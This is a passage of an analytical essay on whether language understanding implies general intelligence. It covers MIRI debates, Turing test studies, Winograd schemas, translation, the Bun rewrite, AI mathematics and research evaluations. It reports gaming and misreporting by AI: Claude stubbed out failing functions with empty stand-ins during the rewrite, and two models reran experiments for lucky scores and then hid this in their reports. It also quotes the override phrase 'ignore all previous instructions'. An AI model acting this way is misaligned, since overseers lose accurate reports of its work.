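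In a footnote, Barnett guessed that specifying objectives had seemed so hard partly because MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand natural language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late to help with alignment. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early, before AI could match humans at general science, and said that this changed some of their models of AI.

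Barnett also cited an exchange from 2010 in which a commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." A reader of Barnett's post explained in the comments that the original commenter was comparing language with chess. Programmers took a few decades to get from chess programs that made legal moves to ones that beat grandmasters, and the commenter doubted that the step from English to controlling the Earth would take that long. That still allows a gap of up to a few decades, which is much longer than Bostrom's very short step. Another reader pointed out that the prediction could still come true. The exchange is some evidence that Yudkowsky expected language to come late, but it contains nothing about specifying goals.

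Bostrom, the reading group and Weston's team used the term "AI-complete", but Barnett, Bensinger and Yudkowsky didn't use it in these remarks. They were arguing only about which abilities would come first. The argument about goals doesn't need the full conversion claim, because it works whenever language understanding arrives too late for programmers to use, whatever the reason.

### Knowing and caring

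Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was giving it the right preferences. He compared good prediction to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help but wouldn't solve the main problem. Soares likewise remembered people arguing that an AI could of course learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and observing people, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

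The record supports them on this point. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett himself quotes, warned that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal would not necessarily pursue it, just as people do not give up contraception when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. The agenda cited Bostrom's book for this point.

Bensinger argued that preferences are harder to teach than facts because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. Faulty reasoning about one subject tends to cause errors in others, whereas an AI with bad values can still be excellent at astrophysics. A critic objected that trainers can also penalise bad choices, in as many examples as they like. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that trainers want to care about maximising the amount of diamond in the universe. If the AI really wants to calculate digits of pi, but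 believes that producing diamonds is the best way to do that, it behaves just as the trainers hope, so training has nothing to correct. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time may not be 95% nice.

These replies don't answer Barnett's claim about specification, because they concern making an AI care, which he had already granted was a separate difficulty. Some critics did address the claim. One commenter objected that if programmers can now point to human values by writing "ask GPT what's good", they could always have written "dial a random phone number and ask". Others thought the comparison unfair because a model built into the system, unlike a stranger on the phone, would have the full context of each decision and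 could keep up. Soares replied to Barnett that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough. He thought the difficulty lay in finding something that would still be good after a superintelligence had pursued it as far as it could.

If machines understand language long before they are generally intelligent, people at least have time to use that ability. Bensinger asked for concrete examples of how this would help. One commenter proposed forcing systems to think in text that people could read. Bensinger answered that MIRI had explored this kind of research in its Visible Thoughts Project, but that having a promising research direction was far from having solved a major part of the problem.

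## What happened when language models did these tasks?

Language models passed the best-known test of common sense in 2019 and a standard Turing test in 2025. In 2026 they translated a program of half a million lines into another programming language and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The conversion claim has therefore held up better for language than for chess, but people still disagree about whether any of these systems has general intelligence.

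### Conversation

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the three-person form of the test. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 1,023 games.

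They tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. In some games they gave the language model background information and told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. In others they also told it to play an introverted 19-year-old gamer who used slang, usually answered in fewer than five words and knew little about the world. Software delayed each reply to imitate the time a person would take to read and type.

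The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Interrogators who could not tell the two apart would do so half the time.

| System | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
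| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

ELIZA served as a check, because it too would have won about half its games if the interrogators had been guessing. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person almost three times out of four, more than the half expected if they couldn't tell the two apart.

Few interrogators asked anything difficult. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Saying something bizarre, or typing a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", exposed the machine more often, but few tried it. Interrogators also tended to be right when they judged a witness human because it did *not* know something. Yampolskiy's proof that the test is AI-complete relied on a judge who can put any problem to the machine, but a machine posing as a teenager who doesn't know much can avoid answering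 most problems. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness and not directly of intelligence.

The games were also short, and half had eight messages or fewer. If a machine sends eight 25-character messages and each character gives an ideal judge 0.01 bits of evidence, the judge ends up with 2 bits, which turns even odds into only 4 to 1. Jones and Bergen suggested trying longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers.

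A follow-up in Finland, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tested whether a less widely spoken language would make imitation harder. The researchers expected that it would, but the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model met the preregistered criterion for passing. With only 36 games, though, the 95% interval for the gap between right and wrong verdicts runs from about −30 to +36 percentage points, so the judges may have had an advantage that the study was too small to detect.

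### Common sense

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas, such as the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, as a test of common sense. Guessing gives 50%, and no system clearly beat that until 2018, when one scored 57.1%. A year later a version of the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1%, about as well as people do. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* explains that the successful systems were language models that researchers had trained further on similar problems.

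Programs failed the test for seven years and then rapidly succeeded within one, which does not fit the idea that the task requires general intelligence. RoBERTa succeeded even though it fills in missing words and cannot hold a conversation. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) attributes its success to weaknesses in the test that a program can exploit without human-level intelligence. A program only has to choose a noun, without showing why it chose that one. Some researchers proposed also asking for an explanation, but good questions of that sort are hard to write, and free-form answers are hard to mark.

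The skill also did not carry over automatically to other systems. Emelin and Sennrich found that translation systems, which needed it too, still lacked it in 2021.

### Translation

Researchers compare translation systems every year at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. The systems translate the same texts, and people judge the results. In one method, error span annotation, the judges highlight each mistake, mark how serious it is and then give an overall score.

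The titles of the organisers' reports, cited in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), show their opinion. In 2023 they wrote that large language models were "here but not quite there yet". In 2024 they wrote that the "LLM era" had arrived but machine translation was "not solved yet". In 2025 they called for an end to evaluation on easy test sets. That call is a sign that the systems had improved, because a test is too easy only once most systems do well on it. It also recalls Bar-Hillel's warning that the last part of the work is the hardest.

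Human-level translation is also getting harder to define. Human judges differ in skill, training and leniency. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some evaluation tasks, language models agree with human judges as well as the judges agree with one another. Agreement varies widely with the languages, the kind of text and the marking scheme, and is sometimes low. If experts can't agree on which translation is better, no score can show that a machine has reached the quality that Bar-Hillel thought required a human.

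### Programming

Bun is a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 moved all 535,496 lines of it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, which caused a steady stream of crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

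Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, Claude started on all 1,448, with about 64 copies running at once. For each file, one copy translated the code, two reviewed it for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it. Later the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies worked through those in the same way. At one stage, when functions would not compile, Claude replaced them with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.

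Bun already had a large set of tests that worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. On one operating system, these tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The Rust version passed them all, and Sumner didn't skip or delete any. The job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Users and developers later found 19 new bugs, which the team has fixed. In one, a line did necessary work inside a check that Rust removes from finished programs, so the finished program skipped that work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found evidence that it was already running on the Rust version.

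This is a huge piece of work, but it isn't programming as Yampolskiy defined it, which starts from a description in ordinary language. The old code specified nearly everything the new code should do, and the tests caught most departures from it. A customer who describes a booking system in three sentences provides neither existing code nor tests. Sumner also chose the strategy and watched the process for most of the 11 days, changing the instructions when something went wrong.

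### From predicting text to proving theorems

Language models began as predictors of text, and their developers have turned them into systems that converse, write programs and do mathematics, whereas nobody could turn the chess computer Deep Blue into a translator. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked language models because they could not reliably multiply. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

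Language models also solved open problems other than the Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to one model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, though it soon withdrew three of the proofs. When they wrote, a few days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the computer-checked statements matched the original problems. Each result took an average of about three hours of computing. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Most of the others needed a general argument.

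Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave unusually full figures for its R1 model. This kind of training raised an early version's score on a difficult American school mathematics exam from about 16% to more than 70%. The computing cost less than $300,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the original model.

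By that measure the step was short, costing about a twentieth as much as the first stage. But the cost of the final run leaves out the research that made it possible. AI companies spent the more than three years between the models that could not multiply and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis developing new methods and larger models. That is a lot of further work, even if the period is short compared with the six decades since Bar-Hillel wrote about the box in the pen.

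The history best fits Chow's looser definition of AI-completeness, which requires only that the methods for one task carry over to other problems. The methods for text prediction, the task Mahoney proposed in 1999, did carry over. There is no similar evidence for translation or Winograd schemas. Nobody built a theorem prover from a finished translator, and the 2019 version of RoBERTa did not lead to notable progress on other problems.

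Bostrom's forecast is harder to judge because there is no agreed test for it. If GPT-4 understood language as well as an adult in March 2023, and general intelligence has still not arrived, then Bostrom's "very short step" has already taken more than three and a half years.

### Can the same systems do research?

AI research is a useful test of how far the conversion has gone because it combines programming and mathematics with deciding what to try. Two evaluations from October 2026 seem to give conflicting results.

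*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training technique. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

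Both models reran almost identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score, then downplayed or omitted this in their reports. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short of it, so thinking of the idea was not the only difficulty.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a much better result for AI. The model receives a research problem, designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent carries the experiments out. On eight tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

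The two results are compatible. TasteVal supplies the problem and the programmer, whereas Epoch AI's models had to do everything themselves. The human standards also differ greatly. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, an average of three per task, and took the best attempt. A published invention is the best of far more attempts, since most ideas that fail never become papers. A model could easily beat the best of three experts on a set problem and still lose to the most successful idea from a whole field.

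TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of problem, which Sherburn counts as part of research taste. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a similar skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Opus 5.5 did best on TasteVal, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says it "remains far from substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers.

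### Did the tasks need general intelligence?

Perhaps these tasks never required general intelligence. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* takes this view of both Winograd schemas and the Turing test, and the evidence on RoBERTa supports it. People concluded the same about chess. But chess programs could only play chess, and it is harder to draw that conclusion about a single model that talks, translates, programs and does mathematics. A trick for working out what a pronoun refers to would not help a model rewrite Bun. A model also could not have remembered the proof of an open problem, because nobody had proved it yet.

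Sven Groppe and Sarika Jain argued in 2024 that programs had solved only restricted versions of AI-complete problems. That fairly describes five minutes of small talk or a rewrite with a million checks, but nobody had simplified the Riemann hypothesis for the machine. Nobody has written down the unrestricted versions either, so a sceptic can always name a harder one. Human translators also could not handle every text in every language.

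Others think the tasks did need general intelligence and that machines now have it. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued this in *Nature* in 2026. They pointed out that nobody expects one person to be good at everything, so it would be unfair to expect that of a machine. Epoch AI's test does not refute them, since very few people could have invented the training technique. The answer depends largely on whether "human-level" means the level of one person or of people in general, the same ambiguity that spoiled Yampolskiy's proof. Even so, an ordinary person can learn a new job over several months, and it is not clear that a model can do this.

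Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made that weakness part of their argument in "A Definition of AGI" (October 2025). They scored models on ten broad abilities drawn from psychologists' work on human intelligence. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics and in reading and writing, but got zero for storing new long-term memories. If abilities are this uneven, success at one task is weak evidence of success at others, and no single task can show that a model has general intelligence. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in an interview that he thought AI's abilities could stay uneven for a long time even within mathematics.

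This account fits the evidence better than the other three, partly because there is a plausible reason for the unevenness. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the evaluations in which agents have made progress cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. A computer can check a proof or run Bun's tests, and developers can use the same kind of check in training. There is no such check for whether a research proposal is worth a year of somebody's time, and experienced researchers often disagree about it. The gaps may still close, as the one in multiplication did after being a favourite example.
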